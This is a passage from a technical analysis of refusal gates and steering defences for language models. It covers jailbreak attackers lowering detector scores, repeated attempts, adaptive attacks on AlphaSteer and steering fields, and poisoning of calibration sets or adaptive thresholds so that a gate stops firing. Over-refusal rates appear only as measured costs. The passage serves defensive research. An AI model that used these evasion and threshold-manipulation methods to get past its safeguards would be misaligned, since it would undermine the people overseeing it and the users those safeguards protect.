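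A prompt that scores just under 2.33 outscores about 99% of harmless prompts, so the AUROC on the log is still 0.98. Lowering the threshold to 2.2 would catch only 24% of attackers' new prompts once they responded to the change, even though on the existing log it would catch the whole cluster, raising detection to 79% and false positives only from 1.0% to 1.4%. If the operator then lowered the threshold to 2.1 based on a new log, detection would really be 27%, not the 82% measured on that log. Catching 79% of new attacks would require a threshold of 0.70, with a false-positive rate of 24%.

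It is a mistake to use attacks made against one threshold to judge another. In an ROC curve drawn from a log of such attacks, detection rises sharply just past the current false-positive rate. This shape suggests that attackers adapted to the threshold, but it can have other causes. For example, the SAA prompts clustered under the MTK detector's threshold even though nobody had written them in response to it.

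Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton describe the same cycle in spam filtering and intrusion detection in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. The adversary changes strategy to get past the current classifier, and the defender updates the classifier on the new threats. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a measure called Stackelberg regret, which compares the classifiers a learner used with the best fixed one in hindsight. It avoids the mistake of assuming that people would have responded to that one in the same way.

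A tester can also avoid the illusion by lowering each prompt's score as far as possible instead of stopping at the threshold. In the example, the recorded scores then have mean 1.5, and their ROC curve, with an AUROC of 0.86, gives the gate's error rates at every threshold when attackers respond. This works as long as the lowest score an attacker can reach doesn't depend on the threshold.

### The least-cost threshold under attack

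It might seem that a developer who expects attackers to lower their scores should lower the threshold too. The cost rule from the section on choosing a threshold shows that this is only sometimes right. Let $\Delta = 3 - b$ be the gap between the harmful and harmless means after the response. The best threshold is still the score at which the density of harmful scores is $\lambda$ times that of harmless ones:

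$$\frac{\varphi(\theta-\Delta)}{\varphi(\theta)} = e^{\Delta\theta - \Delta^2/2} = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta^* = \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln\lambda}{\Delta},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\lambda$ is, as before, the ratio of expected false-alarm cost to expected miss cost.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. The first is the midpoint between the means, which moves down as attackers lower their scores. The second grows in size as the gap shrinks, because a small difference in score is then weaker evidence of harm. When false alarms dominate the cost, $\ln\lambda$ is positive and this term pushes the threshold up. The table shows the result for a budget of 1.5 when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Each cell gives the value without a response, then with one, using the best threshold for each case:

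| A miss is as bad as | $\lambda$ | Best threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 1 | 1.50 → 0.75 | 6.7% → 22.7% | 93.3% → 77.4% |
| 100 false alarms | 10 | 2.27 → 2.28 | 1.2% → 1.1% | 76.8% → 21.6% |
| 10 false alarms | 100 | 3.03 → 3.82 | 0.12% → 0.007% | 48.6% → 1.0% |

In the top row, lowering the threshold is worthwhile, even though the gate then fires on almost a quarter of harmless prompts. Keeping the threshold at 1.50 would leave detection at 50% and produce a loss equivalent to 567 false alarms per 1,000 prompts, compared with 453 at the new threshold.

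In the middle row, the best threshold hardly moves, but the gate reduces the cost per 1,000 prompts only from 100 to about 90, instead of to 35. No threshold does better against a budget of 1.5, so a developer who wants more protection has to improve the score or add another safeguard. In the bottom row, the gate almost never fires at its best threshold.

The best threshold can fall and then rise as attackers grow more capable. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold falls from 2.27 with no response to 2.15 at a budget of 0.85, then climbs to 2.28 at 1.5 and 2.80 at 2. It starts to rise when the gate catches exactly half of harmful prompts. While the gate catches more than half, the threshold is below the peak of the harmful scores. A small shift of those scores towards the threshold puts more harmful prompts near it, so lowering it catches more of them per extra false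 alarm. Once the peak has passed below the threshold, a further shift leaves fewer harmful prompts near it, so lowering it catches fewer per extra false alarm and the best threshold rises.

This calculation holds the share of harmful prompts fixed, but a successful attack could also change it. If news of the attack spread and one prompt in 100 became harmful instead of one in 1,000, with a miss still as bad as 100 false alarms, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.99 and the best threshold to 0.74. A developer who sees attacks succeeding should re-estimate how common they are before deciding whether to move the threshold.

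### Repeated attempts

So far each harmful request has had one chance to pass. If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of getting past the gate, an attacker who makes $k$ attempts gets at least one prompt through with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If a gate misses 5% of harmful prompts, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it. Even then, the attacker may not get a harmful answer, because the model may still refuse on its own.

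Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a prompt word for word gives the same condition score, so the attacker gains nothing against the gate. Rewording changes the score, but some requests score high however people phrase them. Suppose half the variance of harmful scores comes from the underlying request and half from its wording, and the threshold still misses 5% of prompts overall. Then the chance that at least one of 14 rewordings of a randomly chosen request gets past the gate is 29%, compared with 51% if the attempts were independent. If the wording made no difference, the chance would stay at 5%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later attempts than on the first, and could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

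Account limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the operator closes an account after the gate fires three times, an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 5% chance of success will succeed 14% of the time per account. With five accounts, the chance rises to 54%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open another account. The limit does little against an attacker who can compute scores privately and needs to send only one prompt.

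Such limits also affect harmless users. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 8% of people who send 100 harmless prompts would trigger the gate three or more times, if false alarms were independent. At the same threshold, a nurse who sends ten sensitive requests would have about a 50% chance of triggering it that often.

Repetition also gives the operator more evidence. In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) study a detector that observes the same user repeatedly while an attacker distorts the messages. In their simulations, detection approaches 100% and false alarms approach zero as messages accumulate, though more slowly than without distortion. In the example, the average of four independent scores has half the spread of one score. Against an attacker with a budget of 1.5, that average separates harmful from harmless accounts as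 well as a single score did before attackers responded. But Hu and colleagues assume that each user is always normal or always abnormal. The advantage shrinks if an account sends mostly harmless prompts and an occasional harmful one, and the extra evidence comes too late if the first harmful prompt already gets an answer.

### Games between attackers and defenders

Researchers studied this problem in spam filtering and intrusion detection long before anyone built gates for language models. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data don't depend on what the data miner does. That assumption fails in fraud and spam detection, where adversaries change their data to avoid the classifier, and its performance can decline quickly after deployment.

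*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes the relationship as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. The leader is the learner, such as an email provider with a spam filter, and the follower is the spammer. A gate fits this pattern because the developer sets a threshold and attackers respond. The least-cost threshold above is the developer's best move in such a game if the developer can choose only fixed thresholds. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) sets up the same choice for intrusion detectors. The attacker works out the threshold and launches the best attack against it, and the defender picks the threshold that minimizes the resulting loss.

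Hardt and colleagues apply the idea to decisions about people, such as school admissions. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" can then change its features, at a cost, to be accepted. Rejection is worth $-1$ to the Contestant and acceptance $+1$, so a change that turns rejection into acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. This gives the budget an economic meaning, because attackers keep working until further effort costs more than the answer is worth to them.

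Their main results concern *separable* costs, which have the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

for a move from $x$ to $y$. With such costs, Hardt and colleagues prove, the Jury loses nothing by using a simple threshold on $c_2$. Contestants respond by crossing it from up to 2 units away, so a published threshold of $u$ in effect accepts everyone whose $c_1$ exceeds $u - 2$. The Jury can allow for this by moving the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a small example in which the Jury wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 50. It publishes a cutoff of 52 instead and achieves perfect accuracy after people respond.

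The same adjustment fails for a gate when only attackers respond to it. In the admissions example, qualified applicants also raise their scores to meet the stricter cutoff. If harmless users of a gate similarly lowered their scores by up to 1.5, a threshold of 0.83 would restore the original 1% false-positive rate and 75% detection rate, but about 19% of harmless prompts would need rewording to get through. If harmless users reworded nothing, the same threshold would still give 75% detection, but with 20% false positives. In practice, some people will rephrase a refused question and others will give up, so the false-positive rate would fall between 1% and 20%.

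Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal classifier is computationally hard for general cost functions, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers classifiers that are only locally optimal. This difficulty matters less for setting one threshold, because a developer with a fixed score and a known attacker response can try every threshold. The problem becomes hard again if the developer wants to redesign the score to anticipate attacks. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) similarly separates what a system learns from how it uses that knowledge to make decisions.

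Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*) study the problem closest to the gate's, in which a defender chooses a threshold on a given ROC curve. They argue that the usual least-cost rule is optimal only when no rational attacker is trying to avoid detection. In their running example, an attacker tries passwords on a server, and the defender decides how many attempts per second should trigger an inspection. An attacker who knows the threshold tries passwords at the highest rate that won't trigger an inspection. If caught, the attacker loses the use of an internet address, which is much like losing an account.

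Lisý and colleagues used ROC curves from a real intrusion detector to compare the usual least-cost threshold with the best fixed threshold against a rational attacker. The costs differed little in the two cases they plot. This agrees with the middle row of the table above, where adjusting the threshold achieved almost nothing.

Choosing among several thresholds at random helped more. On 34 other curves, it improved the defender's result over the best fixed threshold by 5% to 20%, or 15% on average, when the attacker knew the probabilities but not the threshold in use. When both sides chose at the same time, the average gain was 9%. Randomising helps because an attacker who wants to be safe has to weaken the attack enough to get past the strictest threshold in use. In one case, the attacker used less than half the intensity that the best fixed threshold would have allowed. The size of the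 gain depends on the losses and rewards that Lisý and colleagues assumed, including a reward that rises steadily with intensity.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the defender choose any classifier, and in their solution the defender still sets a random threshold on the attacker's reward. The attacker's best reply is to imitate only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring the highest payoff. The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, like the maker of a malicious app that earns money before it is removed. That assumption fits a gate poorly, because a working gate blocks the answer before the attacker gets anything.

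Researchers have since applied games of this kind to language models. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a game in which the defender is the leader and blocks promising lines of attack in advance. It reports that dense clusters of successful jailbreaks shrank to isolated points. It claims only a local, approximate equilibrium, so the result gives no assurance about attacks far from those the search explored.

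### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The model gives every attacker the same budget, but real budgets probably differ. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* lets the difficulty of changing features vary from person to person and assumes the learner doesn't know it. Suppose that half of harmful prompts come from people who don't respond to the gate and half from people with a budget of 3. The average budget is still 1.5, but at a threshold of 2.33 the gate catches 38% of harmful prompts, compared with 20% when everyone has a budget of 1.5. Prompts from people with a budget of 3 score just like harmless ones, so no threshold can separate the two. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold rises to 2.48, because the gate is now useful only against people who don't respond. A developer therefore needs to estimate the spread of budgets as well as their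 average.

The relation $d_b(\theta) = d(\theta + b)$ does not depend on the scores being normally distributed, although the numbers do. A developer with a list of scores for harmful prompts can apply it by counting the scores more than $b$ above the threshold. The shape of the distribution can make detection fall much more suddenly as the budget grows. If the scores for harmful prompts still averaged 3 but had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gate at 2.33 would catch nearly all of the prompts when the attacker did not respond, 81% against a budget of 0.5, and 5% against a budget of 1. The detection rate measured on fixed prompts would not show how close the gate was to failing.

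The way attackers respond might also differ from the model. In one of Hu and colleagues' games, a detector unaware of the attacker keeps its usual rule, and the attacker can replace any message with any other but pays for departing from the original distribution of messages. The best distortion cuts the density of flagged messages by a constant factor $\kappa$ and spreads the lost probability over the unflagged ones. The detection rate $d$ becomes

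$$\frac{\kappa d}{\kappa d + 1 - d}.$$

In the example, $\kappa = 0.086$ produces the same fall in detection, from 75% to 20%, at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 5% false-positive rate, this model predicts 47% detection and the score-lowering model predicts 44%. At a 20% false-positive rate, they predict 85% and 74%. The two kinds of response have similar effects at the strict thresholds that most deployers would want, but they differ more at much lower thresholds, where the score-lowering model predicts lower detection.

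*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects to the separable costs that Hardt and colleagues use because they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. This is harmless if the condition score is the only feature, since attackers have no reason to raise it. But attackers can change the score only by changing words, and a change that lowers the score by one point for one request may do nothing for another.

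Lowering a request's score may also make the request less harmful, so the assumption most favourable to the attacker is that it stays fully harmful. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, removing a link to malware may get a spam message past the filter, but it makes the message much less useful to the spammer. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey, makes the same point about anomaly detectors. A low threshold forces attackers to give up some effectiveness to stay hidden, but it also gives the defender more false alarms.

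If lowering a request's score also makes it less harmful, the miss rate overstates the damage. Suppose each point of reduction removes half of a request's original harm, so that a quarter remains after 1.5 points. The gate at 2.33 would still miss 80% of harmful prompts, but only 59% of the original harm would get through. A lower threshold would also force attackers to weaken their requests further to pass, a benefit the detection rate doesn't measure. Whether the assumption holds depends on how closely the score follows harm. Removing an alarming term may leave the request just as dangerous, whereas removing a dangerous detail lowers the score by making the request less harmful. A test that measures the budget therefore has to assess the harm in the answers as well as record the scores.

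## Alternatives to one fixed threshold

A developer who finds no acceptable threshold can change the design. They can make the push towards refusal grow with the evidence of harm instead of switching on at one score, use several gates to detect different kinds of harm, or adjust the threshold as the model and its users change. Any of these changes can reduce both kinds of error if it adds information that the condition score lacks. Otherwise, it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, just as moving the threshold does.

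### Steering by degrees

A gate gives a prompt just over the threshold the same push as one far above it. Graded steering varies the push, which seems to do away with the threshold, but the user still gets either an answer or a refusal. Let $g(x)$ be the push that a method applies to prompt $x$, and $u(x)$ the smallest push that would make the model refuse it. The model refuses when

$$m(x) = g(x) - u(x) \ge 0.$$

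The margin $m$ is therefore a score with a threshold of zero. Multiplying every push by a constant gives a new operating point, and the points for all constants form an ROC curve for the whole system.

If $g$ rises with the condition score and every prompt needs the same push to be refused, the model refuses exactly the prompts above a certain score, which an ordinary gate could also do. Grading improves the trade-off only if the push depends on something besides the condition score, or if prompts differ in how much push they need. It can also make mistakes milder, because a slight push may leave a harmless answer intact.

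**AdaSteer** measures a prompt's position along two directions. Zhao and colleagues get the rejection direction by subtracting the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answered from the average of those it refused. The harmfulness direction runs from the answered harmful prompts to answered harmless ones, so despite its name it points towards harmlessness. With positions $p_R$ and $p_H$ measured from the average answered harmful prompt, the steering is

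$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda_r\mathbf{v}_R + \lambda_c\mathbf{v}_H, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r p_R + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c p_H + b_c.$$

The $\lambda_r$ term pushes the model towards refusal, more strongly the further a prompt lies on the compliance side. The $\lambda_c$ term pushes it back towards answering, more strongly the more harmless the prompt looks. Zhao and colleagues cap both strengths because extreme values can garble the output. They call the fit logistic regression, but both formulas are linear.

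Their averages for Llama 3.1 8B show what the second position adds. Among prompts that the unsteered model answered, the average push towards refusal was 0.08 for both one family of attacks and the harmless XSTest questions. But $\lambda_c$ averaged 0.32 for the XSTest questions and 0.01 for the attacks.

AdaSteer still has a threshold. Zhao and colleagues define $\mathbf{v}_R$ as the rejection direction and $\mathbf{v}_H$ as a projection onto it, so at each layer the two terms add up to one net push along a single line. The threshold is in effect a boundary in the plane of the two positions, rather than a cutoff on one score. The constants $b_r$ and $b_c$ move this boundary, and raising $b_r$ makes the model refuse more prompts of every kind. Zhao and colleagues tuned the constants with a grid search on four jailbreak templates and a set of OR-Bench prompts, much as CAST's developers searched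 for a threshold.

With AdaSteer, Llama refused 91.9% of disguised harmful requests, Qwen 91.7% and Gemma 85.9%, far more than with CAST. As the earlier comparison showed, compliance with sensitive harmless requests rose on Llama and Gemma but fell by 3.9 points on Qwen. On Qwen, attacks and harmless prompts had similar positions along the harmfulness direction, so the second measurement added little information.

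In the better-controlled comparison by Canesse and colleagues, AdaSteer also outperformed CAST on both measures on three of four models. The gain probably comes from measuring a second position, not from the particular vector Zhao and colleagues use to push back. When they replaced that vector with the reverse of the rejection vector, Gemma refused attacks more often (91.4%) and complied more often with sensitive but harmless requests (96.6% against 92.8%), though the quality of its ordinary answers fell slightly.

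"Adaptive" in the method's full name refers to the steering strength. Zhao and colleagues tested seven existing types of attack and do not describe revising any of them against AdaSteer, so their figures come from a static evaluation. An attacker who adapted to AdaSteer could try to cross the boundary by changing whichever position is easier to change.

**AlphaSteer** computes the push directly from the activation, by multiplying it by a learned matrix:

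$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\,\boldsymbol{\Delta}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Delta} = \tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}\mathbf{P}.$$

To build $\mathbf{P}$, Sheng and colleagues ran about 14,000 harmless prompts through the model and found the directions along which the activations were smallest. Multiplying by $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part of an activation along those directions, which should be almost zero for a harmless prompt. They then fitted $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}$ by regression on 2,000 harmful prompts so that the product is close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts. The strength $\lambda$ is the same for all prompts.

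Harmless activations never vanish completely along the retained directions, so someone has to decide how small counts as zero. Sheng and colleagues make this decision by choosing a share $p$ of all directions to retain. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show the familiar trade-off. The column for attacks averages their figures for seven kinds, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems:

| Share of directions retained | Attacks refused | XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
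|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49% | 92.4% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 92.4% | 80% |
| 0.6 (default) | 93% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 78.0% | 33% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 11 points of protection but loses four of the 250 XSTest questions. Going from 0.6 to 0.99 adds another 6 points but loses 33 more questions and most of the model's ability to do maths.

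The strength $\lambda$ also acts as a threshold. On one variant of a published attack, Llama refused 2% of prompts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the default. The prompts had similar margins, which crossed zero at almost the same strength, much as the SAA prompts crossed the MTK detector's threshold almost together.

AlphaSteer protects only activations that resemble those of its 14,000 harmless prompts, so these prompts serve as a calibration set. With 3,000 prompts instead, the average score on four tests of usefulness fell from 67.3 to 52.9, while the model still refused over 90% of attacks. Removing the 900 maths problems from the original set changed accuracy on two sets of maths problems by at most four points, so they do not explain why AlphaSteer preserved mathematical ability and CAST destroyed it.

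AlphaSteer reduces compliance only slightly on XSTest but much more on OR-Bench. Sheng and colleagues found a loss of 1.6 points on XSTest for Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of AlphaSteer on the same model, and the refusal rate on borderline harmless questions from OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 25.5%. Differences in training may account for some of this gap, but the loss of compliance evidently can be much larger on one set of sensitive questions than on another.

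In an adaptive test, Sheng and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the steering method and 200 optimisation steps on Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered model refused 57.5% of the resulting prompts, the model with a fixed refusal vector refused 79.5%, and the model with AlphaSteer refused 95.5%. They don't report the number of prompts or the results of a longer search. A convincing test would continue until further effort stopped helping the attacker.

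Neither system in this comparison has a gate, so the test can't show whether AlphaSteer withstands attack better than a gate would. But the fixed vector steers every prompt, as a gate with a detection rate of 100% would. It had produced refusals of every attack in the ordinary tests on this model, yet the adaptive attacker still got about a fifth of prompts past it by overcoming the steering itself. An adaptive attacker can therefore lower the share of prompts refused after a gate fires, as well as the detection rate.

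**The steering field** of Chen and colleagues replaces the matrix with a small neural network that assigns a height $f(\mathbf{h})$ to every activation. Training makes the surface high where the model refuses, flat around harmless prompts, and steep around activations that lead to harmful answers. Steering then moves the activation uphill in 20 small steps:

$$\mathbf{h}^{(k+1)} = \mathbf{h}^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(\mathbf{h}^{(k)}).$$

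Chen and colleagues train the field on simulated activations rather than real attacks. They take activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and shift them to imitate states in which it would comply. They alternate between looking for shifts that the current field corrects poorly and retraining the field on those shifts. They concede that the simulated states may not cover every kind of attack.

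They wanted to avoid depending on known attacks, and they give an example of how that dependence can weaken a defense against other attacks. With training data from only one family of attacks, AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B scored 8.8 on that family and an average of 32.3 on five others, where the average without steering was 59.0. These are StrongREJECT scores, which measure how harmful and specific the answers are from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

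In the main comparison, AlphaSteer's training on Mistral included all six families. Each cell gives the percentage of borderline harmless questions refused, then the average StrongREJECT score over the six:

| Steering | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 / 14.9 | 1.7 / 59.7 | 4.6 / 33.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 24.4 / 5.4 | 25.6 / 5.9 | 25.5 / 4.5 |
| Steering field | 16.6 / 4.0 | 20.7 / 5.3 | 23.3 / 4.5 |

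The field does at least as well on both measures for every model, but it still raises over-refusal by 9 to 19 points. The real increase may be larger, because Chen and colleagues also trained the field on 500 questions from OR-Bench.

The number of steps acts as the threshold here, because the model refuses a prompt if the allotted steps move it far enough uphill. When Chen and colleagues varied the number from 2 to 64, more steps always made answers less harmful and increased over-refusal on all three models. They chose 20 because the gain in safety shrank beyond roughly 16 to 32 steps.

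The shape of the field appears to improve the trade-off somewhat. On Mistral, Chen and colleagues compared the field with a single linear step of the kind AlphaSteer takes. Over-refusal was 20.7% with the field and 23.8% with the linear step, and the average StrongREJECT score over five attacks was 4.9 compared with 5.9. Moving a threshold along one curve can't reduce both errors at once.

Their adaptive test also used Mistral. The StrongREJECT score was 7.10 under one attack that didn't account for the field, 12.55 when the attacker optimised against the steered model, and 15.54 when the attacker could also use the field itself. The attacker's knowledge more than doubled the score, but even the highest score was about a quarter of the unsteered model's 63.34. Comparing 15.54 with AlphaSteer's 95.5% doesn't show which method is better, because StrongREJECT measures how harmful the answers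 are and AlphaSteer's figure is the share of prompts refused.

### Several gates joined by OR

CAST allows several condition vectors, each with its own threshold. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses any prompt scoring above one threshold for adult content or above another for social stereotypes. Separate thresholds let a deployer be strict about one subject and lenient about another. A legal-aid charity, for instance, could switch off the legal-advice gate and keep the rest.

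The price is that false alarms accumulate. Let $A_i$ be the event that gate $i$ fires on a harmless prompt. Adding up the individual probabilities counts a prompt twice if two gates fire on it, so the sum can only overstate the chance that at least one fires:

$$\max_i \mathrm{FPR}_i \;\le\; \Pr(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_k) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{FPR}_i.$$

Three gates with a 5% false-positive rate each have a combined rate of at most 15%. The combined rate is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14.3%, if they fire independently, and 5% if they all fire on the same harmless prompts.

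Detection accumulates in the same way, but only if the gates miss different prompts, because the combination misses a harmful prompt only when every gate misses it. In the invented example, where harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, a gate at a 5% false-positive rate catches 91% of harmful prompts. Three such gates would catch 99.9% if their misses were independent, but still 91% if they all missed exactly the same prompts.

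To judge the combination fairly, one should compare it with a single gate whose threshold is low enough to produce the same 14.3% of false alarms. The last column assumes that an attacker can lower every gate's score by 1.5 with the same rewording:

| Design | False-positive rate | Detection, no response | Detection, budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 5% | 91% | 44% |
| One gate, lower threshold | 14.3% | 97% | 67% |
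| Three gates, independent misses | 14.3% | 99.9% | 83% |
| Three gates, identical misses | 14.3% | 91% | 44% |

If all three gates miss the same harmful prompts, they are clearly worse than one gate with a lower threshold. If only a fixed group of harmful prompts is certain to get past all three, and the remaining misses are independent, the three gates lose their advantage once that group makes up about 30% of each gate's misses.

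The misses of CAST's gates may well overlap, because the gates read the activations of the same model and Lee and colleagues extract their vectors by the same procedure. If several scores depend heavily on alarming vocabulary, a rewording that avoids it lowers them all. An attacker will also concentrate on any wording that gets past every gate. Counting joint misses on a static test set is a useful check, but it can therefore underestimate the overlap an attacker would find.

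Using separate gates for different subjects can also lower detection, because each harmful prompt may concern only one of them. To keep the total false-positive rate below 1%, a developer could allow each of three gates a rate of a third of a percent. In the example, this raises each threshold from 2.33 to 2.71 and cuts detection from 75% to 61%. A specialised gate returns to 75% only if harmful prompts on its subject average 3.39 on its scale instead of 3. Splitting one general gate into three therefore improves detection only if the specialised scores separate harmful from harmless prompts better than the general score does.

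### Recalibrating over time

A gate's threshold applies to scores computed from the model's activations, so updating the model can change the gate's error rates even if the gate itself stays the same. Suppose the example gate's threshold is 2.33 and an update raises every score by 0.5. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%, and detection rises from 75% to 88%. If the update instead lowers every score by 0.5, the rates fall to 0.24% and 57%. The AUROC stays at 0.98 in both cases, so a developer who monitors only the AUROC would miss these changes.

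Resetting the threshold on fresh scores for harmless prompts would correct exactly for both shifts. But an update could also lower only the harmful scores, from an average of 3 to 2.5. Detection would again fall to 57%, and a developer who checked only the harmless scores would not notice. After every update, a developer should rerun both harmful and harmless prompts, and consider rebuilding the condition vector if the gap between their scores has narrowed.

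#### What a conformal threshold guarantees

*Conformal calibration* attaches a guarantee to the choice of threshold. The developer takes $n$ harmless scores and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the $n$ old scores and the next one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. Leaving ties aside, the chance that it exceeds the threshold is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. For 200 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest score, as in the earlier discussion of sampling error. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

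The guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. If harmless users start asking about a new subject, their scores may rank systematically high, and the guarantee then fails until the developer collects new calibration prompts. The guaranteed 1% rate is also an average, so the rate for nurses or any other group may be higher.

The same method can limit misses on harmful prompts. With 999 harmful scores and the threshold at the 50th lowest, the gate misses a new exchangeable harmful prompt 5% of the time. In the example, this puts the threshold at about 1.36, with 8.8% false alarms. But an attacker who rewords a prompt to lower its score breaks exchangeability, because a low rank becomes more likely than a high one. If the attacker can lower scores by up to 1.5, the gate misses 44% of harmful prompts.

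Calibrating on logged attacks does not solve this problem, because of the recorded-attack illusion. Calibrating on prompts whose scores have been lowered as far as possible would restore the guarantee against attackers with the same budget. But the threshold would have to drop to $-0.14$, and the gate would then fire on 56% of harmless prompts. Conformal calibration doesn't change the score, so it can't improve the ROC curve.

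The guarantee for harmless prompts is more reliable, because harmless users have no reason to evade the gate. It still holds during an attack as long as attackers cannot influence the calibration set.

#### Thresholds that follow the traffic

An operator can also update the threshold after every prompt. Let $F_t$ be 1 if the gate fires on prompt $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\gamma$ be a small step size. The rule is

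$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma(F_t - \alpha).$$

Each firing raises the threshold by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ and each silence lowers it by $\gamma\alpha$. Adding up the changes over $T$ prompts gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t - \alpha = \frac{\theta_{T+1}-\theta_1}{\gamma T}.$$

If the threshold stays within a band of width $W$, the share of prompts on which the gate fires differs from $\alpha$ by at most $W/(\gamma T)$. With a band of 6 points and a step size of 0.05, the bound is 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 prompts and 0.12 after 100,000. The derivation does not assume exchangeability, so the result holds even if an attacker writes every prompt.

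This guarantee covers only the share of all prompts on which the gate fires. That share equals the false-positive rate only if the operator feeds the rule prompts known to be harmless, and live traffic is unlabeled. On live traffic, the rule holds the share of firings constant, so a wave of attacks makes the gate less sensitive. Suppose harmful prompts in the example rise from 0.1% to 5% of traffic, and attackers do nothing to lower their scores. To keep firing on 1% of prompts, the gate must raise its threshold from 2.35 to about 3.85, which cuts its detection rate from 74% to 20%.

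Someone could cause this deliberately. With the same step size and a 1% target, 30 firings in a row raise the threshold by almost 1.5 points. If the threshold started at 2.33, the gate would then catch only 21% of harmful prompts, and it would take about 3,000 prompts without a firing to bring the threshold back down. Smaller steps slow such manipulation, but they also slow the threshold's response to real changes in traffic.

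Periodic recalibration has the same weakness if hostile prompts enter the harmless calibration set. If 0.5% of a large calibration set consists of hostile prompts with very high scores, they use up half of the 1% allowance, so the threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.57 and detection drops from 75% to 66%. At 0.9% contamination, detection drops to about 46%. Above 1%, the hostile prompts determine the threshold.

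Attackers can also manipulate the threshold downward. If the operator lowers it whenever an attack gets through, an attacker can keep submitting harmful requests with low scores until the gate refuses many sensitive but harmless requests.

A more cautious operator might recalibrate only after detecting a change in the scores. This works for a model update that shifts every score, but rare attacks barely affect the distribution of all scores. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and attackers acquire a budget of 1.5, the share of all prompts on which the gate fires falls only from 1.07% to 1.02%. A standard one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alert would need about 217,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this drop. By then, about 170 harmful prompts would have passed the gate.

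Recalibrating on a private, checked set of harmless prompts keeps attackers' prompts out of the calibration set, but the set gradually stops resembling real traffic, which can cause the kind of excess false alarms that Tehabsim and colleagues measured. Recalibrating on recent traffic avoids this problem but gives attackers a way to influence the threshold through the prompts they send. An operator can reduce that risk by having people check a random sample before it enters the calibration set, limiting how many prompts any one account contributes, and capping how far the threshold can move without review.
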